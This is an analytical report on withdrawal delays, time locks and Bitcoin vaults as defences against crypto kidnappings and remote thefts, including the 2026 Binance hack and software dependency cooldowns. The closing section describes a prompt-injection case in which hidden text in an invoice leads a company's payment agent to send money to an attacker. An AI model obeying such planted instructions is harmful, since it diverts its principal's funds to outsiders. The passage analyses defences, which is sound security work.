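In April 2026, armed intruders in northwest France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000, according to The Block. With a 24-hour withdrawal delay, the intruders would have had to hold all five people overnight and through the next day, when an employer or school might ask where they were. Some gangs would probably have given up rather than wait that long.

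Other gangs have held people for much longer. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and his wife from their home in central France. They demanded €10 million in cryptocurrency, cut off one of his fingers and sent a video to his business associates. Police rescued him after a 48-hour manhunt and found his wife tied up in a car boot. CertiK reports that kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026. They demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar a coin, and his family reportedly paid 3 million. The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million.

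These cases don't show how long the captors would have waited. The French intruders left when they had the money, the police ended the Balland kidnapping, and the Malaysian gang stopped when the family paid. Each gang might have waited much longer. The common 48-hour delay would have been too short for the Malaysian gang and might have been too short for Balland's kidnappers. A week-long delay would have been longer than both captivities, but either gang might still have waited it out.

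A delay on the victim's own account would also not have protected the money demanded in either kidnapping, because the captors were asking other people to pay. If the family or company also keeps its coins behind a delay and wants to pay, the kidnappers may hold the captive for those extra days.

The break-even formula from the Italian bank robberies gives a rough idea of the risk that a delay would have to create. Rearranged, it shows that waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of capture during the wait reaches:

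**p = Y / (Y + D)**

Here *Y* is the prize and *D* is the cost of capture, as in the earlier formula. Suppose three attackers expect to split €900,000 equally, and each would lose €285,000 if caught, the median for the Italian robbers. Each would wait unless he thought the chance of capture was above 51 percent. Kidnappers probably have more to lose than bank robbers. If their cost of capture were five times as high, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent.

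For the 51 percent case, a 48-hour delay works only if the risk of capture is at least 1.5 percent an hour. That is one-sixtieth of the risk in an Italian bank, but it may still be more than a gang faces in an isolated house. With a seven-day delay, the required risk falls to about 0.4 percent an hour, and with a 90-day delay, to 0.8 percent a day. Few gangs could feed and guard a prisoner for three months at a risk that low, so the longest delays should deter almost any captors who understand them.

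This calculation assumes that the people taking the risk also decide whether to go ahead. But in many recent attacks, according to CertiK, organisers who are sometimes abroad choose the victim, control the money and recruit young men through messaging apps to carry out the attack for a fixed fee. Some recruits act under threat. French police had arrested about 200 people in such cases by mid-2026, including several dozen minors, yet organisers could still find recruits. An organiser loses little when the police catch a recruit, so the recruits' extra exposure during a delay will barely affect the organiser's decision. A delay can still deter an organiser if it makes payment unlikely.

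### Attackers who don't know or don't believe

SwissBorg says its withdrawal delay "removes the attacker's incentive" and works as a signal to anyone who might threaten a customer. But attackers can't see that signal until they have opened the victim's app. Pharmacies announce their time-delay safes at the door, but cryptocurrency owners are better off hiding that they own any cryptocurrency. Eight of the ten people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed advised keeping a low profile.

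Attackers may know a lot about an owner without knowing about the delay. French authorities accuse a tax official of selling files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners that included their addresses, phone numbers and holdings. An attacker with such a file can see that an owner is an attractive target, but not how quickly the owner can pay.

Delays could still deter attacks if they were common enough that criminals expected them. Customers currently have to turn most of them on, so an attacker has good reason to assume that a given victim has not done so. Coinbase's closing of its vaults may also leave some customers without a delay they used to have. An exchange that delayed all large withdrawals by default could advertise the delay without identifying any customer as rich. Ontario's safes similarly work best when every pharmacy has one.

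A victim can at least prove that a delay exists by showing the countdown in the app, which is easier to believe than a bank cashier's word about a time lock. But the countdown cannot prove that the victim has no other coins, and captors who are disappointed by one account may use torture to find another. In October 2025, kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured the entrepreneur Roman Novak and his wife Anna for access to wallets that the kidnappers thought held $500 million. They killed both when the wallets contained too little, according to the *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. The case did not involve a delay, but captors might react to one in the same way.

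Security companies disagree about what a victim should have ready to hand over. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* recommends a decoy wallet holding a small but believable amount. Casa, which helps people guard their own bitcoin, warns against relying on a decoy because too much can go wrong. An ordinary spending wallet also gives the attackers something to take, and it involves less deception because the owner can truthfully say that the rest is behind a delay.

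### Evidence of an effect

No study appears to have measured whether withdrawal delays reduce attacks, and the companies that sell delays have published no comparison of customers with and without them. The two transfers that victims stopped do show that a delay can save money after an attack.

A recent drop in the success rate of attempted thefts could be mistaken for such evidence. The share that ended in payment fell from 67 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes this to a wave of less selective attacks in France, The Block reported. Earlier gangs chose their victims more carefully, so they more often found someone who could pay.

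Even if withdrawal delays reduced the risk of attack, the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 5 percent of likely victims had a delay. If delays made no difference, these people would have suffered about four of the 72 attacks in 2025, and about two if delays halved their risk. Chance could easily produce that gap. Researchers would also have to find out which victims had delays, and many victims never report the attack.

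Comparing what happened during attacks would need fewer cases. Exchanges know when a customer cancels a delayed withdrawal and later reports coercion. If they published how often this happened, how long the attackers stayed and whether anyone was hurt, owners could judge whether a delay made captors leave or become more violent.

### Casa's objections to time locks

Casa accepts that making coins impossible to move would protect them from captors, but for years it declined to offer time locks, for reasons it gave in *Bitcoin Multisig Time Locking Challenges*. Its customers use wallets with several keys, for example five, of which any three can authorise a payment. They keep the keys in different places, so an attacker would have to travel with the victim to collect them. Casa holds one key for emergencies.

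Casa's main objection to time locks is that they also stop the owner from reacting to trouble. If a customer loses a key or suspects that someone has copied it, Casa's normal remedy is to move the coins to a new set of keys, which is impossible while they are locked. In another post, Casa argues that slowing an attacker down is better than locking the coins, because the owner can still move them to safety.

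Locking only some of the keys would avoid this problem but create others. Bitcoin's rules attach the lock to a whole set of spending conditions, so giving each key its own opening date makes those conditions long and complicated. This raises payment fees and makes the customer's transactions easy to recognise on the public ledger, which is dangerous for people trying not to attract attackers.

Recovery would also become harder. Casa gives its customers instructions for retrieving their coins with other software if the company disappears. With time locks, customers would need a record of the opening dates as well, and Casa doubted that any easy-to-use program could read it. Customers would therefore depend more on Casa's own software.

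Some of these objections have weakened. Casa was writing before Taproot, a change to Bitcoin that lets a payment reveal only the condition it uses. The company expected Taproot to lower the fees and improve privacy, but not to solve the recovery problem.

The 2023 talk *timelock enabled safety and recovery use cases for bitcoin users* addressed the related fear that a mistake could lock coins away for good. Bitcoin's ledger grows by one numbered block of payments about every ten minutes, and an owner can lock coins until a chosen block. A mistyped number could put that block more than 9,500 years away. But a lock that counts from when the coins arrived cannot last longer than about 455 days. This limits the damage from a mistake, although more than a year without access could still ruin someone who needed the money.

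The objection about lost or stolen keys applies less to a delay that starts with a withdrawal request, because the owner can begin moving the coins at any time and then only has to wait. Casa now offers such a delay itself, called Guardian Mode. Customers who switch it on must hold a live video call with two Casa advisers for every transaction, and the company adds the final signature 48 hours later. Casa introduced it mainly against fraudsters who talk people into sending their coins. It also promotes the mode as a defence against violence, arguing that an attacker who forces a customer to make the call still cannot shorten the wait.

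Unlike an automatic countdown, the video call also gives two outsiders a chance to notice that something is wrong. But the customer has to trust Casa to refuse an early signature and to be available when the two days are over. Moving coins away from a compromised key would presumably take the same two days. The 48-hour wait is also shorter than the four days for which the Malaysian kidnappers held their victim.

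## Bitcoin vaults that enforce a waiting period

Casa's customers have to trust the company not to sign early. A Bitcoin vault replaces that trust with conditions attached to the coins. The computers that keep the ledger reject any payment that breaks these conditions, so neither a company employee nor an owner under threat can shorten the wait.

Möser, Eyal and Sirer published the first formal vault design in *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016). They expected thieves to keep stealing private keys, so they tried to make the thefts less rewarding.

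### How coins leave a vault

The owner of a vault has two keys, a spending key for ordinary withdrawals and a recovery key that stays offline for emergencies. The coins go through four steps:

1. The owner deposits coins in the vault. From there they can move only to a waiting stage.
2. To withdraw them, the owner signs a request with the spending key and publishes it. The wait begins when the request enters a block on the public ledger.
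3. The coins stay where they are for a fixed number of blocks. Möser and colleagues used 100 blocks as an example, which is about 17 hours.
4. If nobody intervenes, the owner can then spend the coins freely. At any time before that, the owner can use the recovery key to send them somewhere safer.

A vault works like a time-delay lock because the countdown starts with the withdrawal request. The wait varies because blocks arrive at irregular intervals. A 144-block delay averages 24 hours but can last 20 or 28.

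A watchtower's job is to detect unauthorised requests in time. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes some watchtowers that only alert the owner and others that also start the recovery. The second kind holds a signed transaction that can only send the coins to the owner's recovery wallet, so a thief who breaks into the watchtower can disrupt withdrawals but cannot take the coins.

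Owners can run a watchtower themselves or hire an operator to run one. A hired operator might take a bribe, so Swambo and colleagues suggest hiring several who do not know about one another. Only one needs to be honest, but each learns something about the owner's finances.

A thief could try to avoid attention by sending the request privately to a miner, one of the operators who add blocks to the ledger. This gains him little, because the wait begins only when the request appears in a public block.

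### What a thief can do with each key

The danger of a stolen recovery key depends on the vault's design. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (Bartoletti, Lande and Zunino, 2020) compares a basic vault with a recursive one. In the basic vault, the recovery key can send waiting coins anywhere immediately, while in the recursive vault it can only send them back into the vault.

| Keys the thief has | Basic vault | Recursive vault |
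|---|---|---|
| Spending key | Can request a withdrawal, which the owner can stop | Can request a withdrawal, which the owner can stop |
| Recovery key | Can take the coins as soon as the owner requests a withdrawal | Can only block the owner's withdrawals |
| Both | Can request a withdrawal and take the coins without waiting | Cannot take the coins as long as the owner keeps sending them back |

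The original 2016 design was already recursive. Using the recovery key sends the coins to a new address, where they must wait another 100 blocks. If a thief and the owner each have both keys, they can keep cancelling each other's withdrawals.

Many later designs instead fix the recovery address when the owner sets up the vault. A thief then has to steal the keys to that address and wait for coins to arrive there. If the owner discovers that the keys were stolen, Swambo and colleagues advise letting the waiting period run out and moving the coins to a new vault, because starting a recovery would deliver them to the thief.

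### Vaults under Bitcoin's current rules

Bitcoin's rules let an owner set conditions for who can spend coins and when, but offer no practical way to restrict where the coins go next. Swambo and colleagues get around this by signing transactions in advance and deleting the key.

The owner creates a temporary key and prepares a deposit that only this key can spend, but does not publish it yet. The owner uses the key to sign a withdrawal request and a recovery transaction, then deletes the key and publishes the deposit. Nobody can sign any other transaction for those coins, so they can move only in the ways the owner has already approved.

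The waiting period depends on the key having been deleted, which cannot be verified from the ledger. A thief who copied the key before its deletion can sign a payment that skips the wait. To reduce this risk, the owner can create a separate temporary key on each of several devices and require signatures from all of them. A thief then cannot skip the wait as long as at least one device deletes its key properly.

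Pre-signed vaults are also awkward to use. An owner who loses the signed withdrawals can lose the coins. O'Beirne and Sanders (2023) point out in *BIP 345* that the owner must fix the amounts in advance, repeat the whole setup for every deposit and never reuse a vault address. A fee chosen years earlier may also be too low to get a recovery into a block before the wait ends. Swambo and colleagues accept that their system is not worthwhile for small sums or for people without some training.

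### Proposals to build vaults into Bitcoin

A covenant is a condition that restricts what the next transaction can do with a coin. If Bitcoin supported covenants directly, owners could build vaults without deleting keys. Several Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs) would add this support.

BIP-119, known as CTV, would let an owner attach to a coin a fixed template for its next transaction, but the owner would have to choose the amounts in advance. BIP-345 would have added vault instructions that let an owner withdraw part of a balance and choose the destination when requesting the withdrawal.

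Naming the destination in the request would also let the watchtower check it against a list of approved addresses. Wang explains in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* that a theft otherwise looks the same as a normal withdrawal until the wait is over.

BIP-345 is now closed. In *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* (May 2025), O'Beirne wrote that BIP-443 had essentially replaced it, because BIP-443 supports the same vaults with a more general instruction and less code. Ingala's *BIP 443* (2025) was still a draft in August 2026, and its activation method was undecided.

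CTV has got further. In June 2026, Stacked's *The first real soft-fork fight since Taproot* reported that CTV had activation software and a start date for the first time. But no miners were signalling support, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Activation*. Another proposal, OP_CAT, has a finished specification but no activation software. *OP_CAT Use cases series 3* describes a vault that OP_CAT's supporters have run on a test network.

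None of these proposals has taken effect. Wang concludes that pre-signed transactions are still the most practical way to build a vault under the current rules.

### How much a thief can expect to take

Swambo and colleagues argue that the most likely thefts from a vault would bring in so little that thieves would be deterred from trying. They base this on incentives, without data on thieves. The industry was not yet using vaults when they wrote, so there were no attempted thefts to count.

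Suppose an owner splits $1 million equally among ten vaults, and a thief has everything he needs to withdraw from all of them. Each hour, there is a chance *q* that the watchtower notices the attempt and the owner recovers all the coins. The thief's chance of getting through a delay of *d* hours is (1 − q)^d. If he requests all ten withdrawals at once, his expected take is $1 million × (1 − q)^d.

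| Chance of being noticed each hour | 6-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 72-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $941,000 | $786,000 | $485,000 |
| 5% | $735,000 | $292,000 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $531,000 | $80,000 | $500 |

A working watchtower should do much better than 10 percent an hour. An owner who checks the ledger now and then might manage something closer to the lower rates. At 1 percent an hour, the thief still gets nearly half the money on average, even with a three-day delay.

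Splitting the balance does not help in this case, because the thief can empty all ten vaults together, but it does help against a more patient thief. In Swambo and colleagues' design, released coins go to an everyday wallet. A thief with that wallet's keys can wait until the owner makes a withdrawal and the delay ends, then take the coins before the owner spends them. The watchtower cannot prevent this, because the owner did request the withdrawal. The owner discovers the theft when the next payment fails, and can then send the other nine vaults to recovery.

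The patient thief, who waits for a single vault, gets $100,000 whether the delay is 6 hours or 72. If the hourly chance of being noticed is 5 percent, emptying everything at once earns a thief less than waiting once the delay exceeds about 45 hours. Lengthening the delay further doesn't help, and the owner gains more by using smaller vaults. With fifty vaults of $20,000 each, the patient thief gets $20,000, but the owner pays more in fees and has more signed transactions to look after.

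A vault that fixed the destination at the time of the request, as BIP-345 proposed, would prevent this kind of theft because the coins would go straight to the person the owner was paying. The thief could still take the coins if the owner sent them to a wallet whose keys the thief had.

### When nobody is watching

The table also assumes that every hour brings a new chance to notice the theft. But a watchtower that has crashed, or that the thief has disabled, will still notice nothing in the seventy-second hour. Swambo and colleagues count this among the catastrophic failures. A thief who has the everyday wallet's keys and the signed withdrawals, and can silence the watchtower, may take everything.

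If there is a 5 percent chance that the watchtower is not working and nobody else is checking, the thief's expected take is at least $50,000, however long the delay. If a working watchtower has a 10 percent chance of stopping the theft each hour, a 72-hour delay leaves him with about $50,500, compared with $500 in the table. A second watchtower with the same failure rate would reduce this to about $3,000 or less, if the two fail independently. An owner who already has a three-day delay would probably gain more from a second watchtower than from a fourth day.

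### A thief with little to lose

If the owner stops the withdrawal, a thief in another country usually fails to get the coins but suffers no other loss. Because he doesn't risk capture, he has no break-even delay like the one calculated for bank robbers.

What might deter a remote thief is the effort of getting the keys. If the effort costs *c* and the vaults hold *Y*, his expected profit from emptying them all at once is:

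**(1 − q)^d × Y − c**

Setting this to zero gives the delay at which the attack stops being worthwhile:

**d = ln(Y/c) / [−ln(1 − q)]**

If the vaults hold $1 million, a theft has a 10 percent chance of being noticed each hour, and the attack takes $5,000 worth of effort, the delay needed to deter a thief is about 50 hours. If the effort costs only $500, the delay rises to 72 hours. The delay deters theft almost entirely by making the owner more likely to recover the coins. A patient thief is harder to deter, since even a $20,000 vault is worth $5,000 of effort.

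This calculation applies only to a thief who has not yet obtained the keys. Once he has them, a withdrawal request costs him only the transaction fee, so it is worth trying even for an expected take of $500. He may also not know about the vault when he chooses his target, because in the common designs the ledger shows only a coded summary of the vault's conditions until someone spends from it.

Some thieves steal keys in bulk and spend very little effort on each victim. In July 2026, according to Wang, attackers reconstructed the private keys of people using Coldcard, a device for storing keys, and drained more than 5,200 addresses. A few vaults among thousands of addresses would hardly have discouraged them, but the owners of those vaults might have got their coins back.

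A vault may deter kidnappers more than remote thieves, because kidnappers risk capture while they wait. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest a one-week delay for withdrawals and a longer one for coins sent to recovery. The owner could prove to an attacker that neither route gives immediate access, without relying on a company's word. As with the delays that companies run, this helps only if the attackers believe the proof and are unwilling to hold someone for a week. Swambo and colleagues also recommend a hidden way for an owner under threat to trigger the recovery, though using it could be dangerous if the attackers noticed.

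### Stalemate and ransom

When a thief has both keys to a recursive vault, neither the thief nor the owner can withdraw the coins without the other's cooperation. A longer waiting period lets the owner hold the thief off with fewer cancellations. With a 100-block delay, the owner might have to cancel a withdrawal about ten times a week, even if each cancellation came just before the deadline. A 1,000-block delay would reduce this to about once a week. But the owner would have to keep watching indefinitely, because the thief could take the coins if a single withdrawal went uncancelled.

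Möser and colleagues recognised that the thief could offer to give up the coins in return for a share. They argued that contacting the victim would take effort and give investigators a lead. It is one of the few steps that increase a remote thief's risk of being identified, though using anonymous messages carefully could keep that risk low.

Some designs let the owner end the stalemate by destroying the coins. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016), a plain-language account of the original proposal, concludes that a thief cannot profit and so is unlikely to attack a vault.

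That conclusion seems too strong. An owner with $1 million at stake would be better off paying a $300,000 ransom than destroying everything, and the thief knows this. A thief with the recovery key can also threaten to destroy the coins himself, and he has less to lose by doing so. The owner's option to destroy the coins deters theft only if thieves believe that the owner would rather lose everything than pay. An owner who wants to pay also has to trust a criminal to keep the bargain.

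### The owner's cost of waiting

A longer delay makes recovery more likely but also keeps the owner from using the coins for longer. Some exchanges let customers sell during a withdrawal delay, but an owner who needs to move coins out of a vault before selling them has to wait. If the price falls 5 percent during a three-day wait, an owner trying to sell $100,000 worth of coins loses $5,000.

False alarms are also burdensome. For a full recovery in Swambo and colleagues' system, the owner has to bring the recovery wallet into everyday use, set up a new recovery wallet and deposit the coins in new vaults. A thief who has stolen only the signed withdrawals can force the owner to do all this, even though the thief can't take anything.

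Owners who find the wait inconvenient may withdraw more at a time or keep more in a hot wallet. Those coins have no delay, so a 72-hour vault may protect less money than a 24-hour vault if the longer wait leads the owner to keep $200,000 in a hot wallet instead of $20,000.

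## Large remote thefts from cryptocurrency platforms in 2026

An exchange cannot keep all its coins behind a delay, because customers expect to be paid quickly. Exchanges therefore keep some of their money in hot wallets, which pay out without a person approving each transfer (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). One such wallet at Binance, the world's largest exchange, had sent 18.9 million payments.

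On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance's hot wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. The withdrawal lock that Binance had offered customers since May could not have stopped the theft, because it blocks withdrawals from a customer's account and the attackers took coins from the exchange's own wallets.

### How the theft unfolded

Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* summarises the preliminary account Binance published on November 3. In June, an engineer installed a tampered copy of a common software tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, a fake recruiter interviewed a second engineer by video and set a programming task that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI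 tool to reach the systems of two more engineers. There they found a credential that let them run their own programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they reached the service that signs transactions.

The times below combine Binance's account with two reconstructions from public ledgers: Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* and a report by the security company Blockaid, translated in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). The time of the freezes comes from Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

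| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | Attackers move 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five hot wallets |
| 20:20 | They give their own program control of a large hot wallet on Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether |
| 20:24 | A single transaction takes about $2.5 billion from that wallet |
| By 20:36 | Ten more Binance wallets send coins to the same address |
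| About 21:00 | The companies Tether and Circle freeze about $1.8 billion of the stolen dollar tokens they had issued |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes 2,961.9 ether |
| 00:10 | Binance finishes revoking the attackers' control of one of the wallets |

Binance suspended withdrawals during the attack, but the thefts continued. Since 2025, Ethereum has let the holder of an ordinary wallet delegate control to a program. The attackers got Binance's signing service to approve such a delegation, and their program could then move coins without using the exchange's withdrawal system. Binance had split signing authority between several systems, so no single key could cancel the delegation, and staff had to devise a procedure for doing so.

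### A 24-hour hold on large transfers

Austin Campbell, founder of the firm Zero Knowledge Group, responded to the theft by proposing an automatic 24-hour hold whenever anyone tries to move $1 billion. Basis Desk's *Austin Campbell Calls for 24-Hour Clock on Crypto Moves* (2026), a machine-written summary of a podcast interview, reports that Campbell compared the hold to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. Since the theft, Binance has announced tighter signing controls and more monitoring, but no time locks or caps on large transfers.

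A one-day delay would have given Binance enough time to respond. Blockaid's system raised an alarm within two minutes of the $2.5 billion transfer, and Binance revoked the delegation about four hours after the first theft. If the coins had still been in its wallets then, staff would have had another 20 hours to make sure the attackers had no other way in.

But the hold would have worked only if the attackers could not get around it. A timer in the withdrawal system would have failed just as the suspension did. A timer in the signing service might have worked if the attackers could not change it. Blockaid concluded that they had a copy of the wallet's private key, in which case they could have signed transfers on their own computers and avoided both timers. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence of a leaked key. Only a condition attached to the coins,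 as in a vault, would have worked whether or not the key had leaked. Sargent's time lock likewise worked even against a robber who knew the combination.

The $1 billion threshold is another weakness. At the price a few days later, the XRP taken in the first four minutes was worth about $300 million, too little to trigger the hold. The $2.5 billion transfer would have triggered it, but attackers who knew the rule could have split the whole haul into seven transfers of about $900 million each. Most thefts are also far smaller. According to Fortune (2026), the analytics firm TRM Labs counted a record 207 attacks in six months of 2026, with total losses of about $972 million, so none of them can have reached the threshold.

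Counting all of an exchange's transfers over 24 hours towards the limit would stop thieves from evading it by splitting a theft into smaller transfers. It would also affect ordinary customers' withdrawals, especially when many customers try to withdraw at once.

### When customers rush to withdraw

Binance reopened withdrawals in stages from November 1, starting with bitcoin, according to Stone's *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (2026). In the first nine and a half hours, customers withdrew $3.64 billion more than they deposited. *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (International Business Times UK, 2026) put net withdrawals at $4.72 billion by the following afternoon. That was under 3 percent of the $171 billion Binance held, but equal to about three-quarters of the amount stolen.

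At the pace of those first hours, customers would have used up a total limit of $1 billion a day in about two hours and forty minutes. Everyone else would have had to wait without knowing whether the exchange could still pay. Campbell's rule, if it applied only to single transfers of $1 billion, would have delayed hardly any withdrawals. A total limit is hard for thieves to evade, but it also keeps customers from withdrawing their money.

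Sandle (2026), in *Crypto exchange hacks expose a second danger*, suggests that such a rush to withdraw can test an exchange more severely than the theft itself. A delay could make a rush more likely, because customers who expect to queue have a reason to ask for their money at the first rumour. It would also leave them exposed for longer if the exchange was insolvent. Binance had promised to cover the losses and replaced most of the missing coins before it reopened, which may be why withdrawals stayed small relative to its holdings.

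Customers also have to wait after a successful theft, even if the platform has no planned delay. Binance kept withdrawals closed for more than two days, and some restrictions were still in place on November 2, according to International Business Times' *Binance Customers Are Pulling Billions After a Record Crypto Hack* (2026). The operator of the Liquid Network, a system for trading bitcoin-backed tokens, paused conversions back into bitcoin after an attack in September 2026. One company warned its customers that they might wait up to 30 days, although it called this an educated guess, according to Whale Alert's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network peg-outs after hack* (2026). A 24-hour hold that prevented such thefts could spare customers these longer waits, but it would also delay their withdrawals on every other day.

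An exchange could instead pay customers at once from its hot wallets and delay only the transfers that refill them from cold storage. A thief could then take no more than the hot wallets held. But with a 24-hour wait for refills, the hot wallets would have to hold enough for a full day of withdrawals. Binance would have needed well over $4 billion in them to cover a day like the one after it reopened. A shorter wait would reduce the amount needed but give staff less time to stop a fraudulent refill.

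### Seven blocked withdrawals at Sovryn

A 24-hour wait did save some money at Sovryn two days after the Binance theft. Sovryn is a decentralised finance protocol, a set of programs on a public ledger that people use to lend and trade cryptocurrency without a bank or broker. One of its safeguards, Perimeter, holds withdrawals for 24 hours after someone requests them.

According to Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol*, which draws on Sovryn's own report, attackers used three transactions on October 31 to drain a net 604,575 units of a token called XUSD and about four units of another token tied to bitcoin. The team suspended lending and margin trading. At 21:39 UTC it blocked two accounts that had requested seven further withdrawals, which stopped the 66,134 XUSD in those requests from leaving.

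The wait therefore saved about a tenth of the XUSD that the attackers took or tried to take that day. On November 1, a separate attack on a trading pool sent another 541,456 XUSD to an attacker's wallet. Sovryn has not established whether the same people were responsible. It counts the losses from the two incidents differently, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

It is not known why the attackers requested withdrawals that they would have to wait a day for. They may not have known about the delay, or they may have had no faster way to move that part of the money. They also had little reason not to try, since each request cost them only a small fee.

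The delay did not deter the attackers, but it gave the team time to find and block the two accounts. If nobody had acted by the next day, the seven withdrawals would presumably have gone through.

Sovryn's response also affected its other customers. In early November, it was still suspending lending and margin trading, including withdrawals from the lending pools, and had set no date for reopening them.

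### Exits without a delay

The money Sovryn lost apparently left by routes that were not subject to the 24-hour wait. At Binance, the thieves' program kept moving coins by another route after the exchange had closed its withdrawal system.

Trading can let a thief move money out of a customer's account even when every withdrawal is delayed. For example, a thief who has taken over an account on an exchange with a 24-hour withdrawal delay can use the customer's money to buy a nearly worthless token at an absurd price from a second account he controls. The customer then loses most of the balance without anyone requesting a withdrawal.

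The thief still has to wait 24 hours to withdraw from the second account. But the customer, who could have cancelled a withdrawal from his own account, can't cancel one from the thief's. Only the exchange can stop the payment, and it first has to recognize that the two accounts are connected.

A thief can come out ahead by giving up much of the money for a faster exit. If, as in the vault example, there is a 10 percent chance each hour that someone cancels the withdrawal, waiting out a 24-hour delay for $1 million is worth about $80,000 to the thief on average. If he can get the money out immediately through bad trades that lose 30 percent of it, he keeps $700,000, and he would prefer the trades unless they lost more than 92 percent. The customer is certain to lose the full $1 million if the thief makes the trades, but has about a 92 percent chance of losing nothing if the thief waits.

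A longer withdrawal delay makes a faster exit more attractive. If the delay in this example were 72 hours, waiting would be worth only about $500 to the attacker, and almost any trade would be better. The attacker therefore faces roughly the delay of the fastest exit, at least for as much money as can pass through it.

Exchanges could block this route by delaying trades too, but customers tolerate long withdrawal delays partly because they can still sell when prices fall. A narrower rule might reject trades at prices far from the market price, or hold the proceeds of any trade that wipes out most of an account. Such rules would sometimes affect honest customers who had traded badly. Thieves could still make many smaller trades at slightly bad prices, but this would take longer and give the customer or the exchange a chance to notice.

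### Attackers who do not fear arrest

On October 31 the FBI attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies involvement. The FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

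Hackers who work for a state that shelters them have little reason to expect arrest. Their expected loss from capture is close to zero, so under the formula for bank robbers almost any wait would be worthwhile. They are also patient. The people who robbed Binance had been working on the theft since June, so another 24 hours would hardly have mattered to them.

Tracing and freezing the coins afterwards may not cost the thieves much either. Binance said about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of what the attackers took, had been frozen or intercepted. But the thieves converted most of the rest into ether, which, like bitcoin, has no issuer that can freeze it. The analytics firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, and the funds moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes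 stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. Freezes would hurt the hackers mainly if launderers started paying less for stolen coins.

These hackers can lose their access to the platform if an attack fails. North Korea's best teams carry out only a few carefully targeted attacks a year, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), so a failure may waste months of work. A high chance of failure could therefore deter them in principle, or at least lead them to target an exchange without a withdrawal delay.

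Suppose an attack like the one on Binance costs $10 million to prepare. If staff have a 50 percent chance each hour of noticing the pending transfers and cancelling them all, the formula for remote vault thefts gives a break-even delay of only about nine hours.

That result depends on staff being able to cancel. If there is a 1 percent chance that the attackers have disabled cancellation, the attack is worth at least $63 million on average, however long the delay. The exchange would have to get that chance below about 1 in 600 to make the attack unprofitable. Binance took hours to work out how to revoke a single delegation, so an exchange that adds a delay should also rehearse cancellation and run the cancellation process on systems that someone inside the signing service cannot reach.

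## Delays against hostile or compromised AI agents

The hackers who robbed Binance had little reason to fear arrest, but they could still have lost months of work if the theft had failed. When an attack uses an AI agent, it is harder to tell who would lose anything if it failed. That depends on whether an outsider is steering a company's agent, an attacker is running his own agents, or the agent itself is hostile.

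### An outsider steering a company's agent

Suppose an outsider hides instructions in an invoice, and a company's payment agent follows them and requests a transfer to the outsider's account. The hazard rate is the chance in each hour that somebody notices the payment or the hidden text and stops the transfer. If nobody works at night, the rate may be zero from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

The police are unlikely to find the attacker, so if his attack is discovered, he mainly loses the use of that trick. The company can remove the text, block his account and warn others. He loses a lot if the same wording works on fifty companies' agents, but almost nothing if he can write a new invoice in five minutes.

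The agent may learn of the delay when the payment tool replies that the transfer is pending. This won't deter it, because it treats the hidden text as a legitimate order. The outsider may not find out until the money fails to arrive. To deter him, the company would have to publish the delay, as pharmacies do with signs on their doors.

### How soon people find malicious software

The best measurements of how long planted material stays hidden come from software. Most programs include other people's packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who takes over an author's account can publish a malicious version of a package, and automatic tools may install it in many projects within minutes. A dependency cooldown makes those tools ignore any version that has been public for less than a set time, often a few days.

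GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone tricked a package author into revealing login details and published malicious versions of more than a dozen packages, which had over 2 billion combined weekly downloads. The malicious versions rewrote cryptocurrency addresses in web applications and were online for about two hours. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the makers of Dependabot, npm, uv and several other tools added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026, mainly in response to such attacks.

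*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them (88 percent), and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. None is known to have stayed online longer than two and a half days, so a three-day cooldown would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

A smaller sample gave a less favourable result. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. Both samples include only detected attacks, so they probably make cooldowns look more effective than they are.

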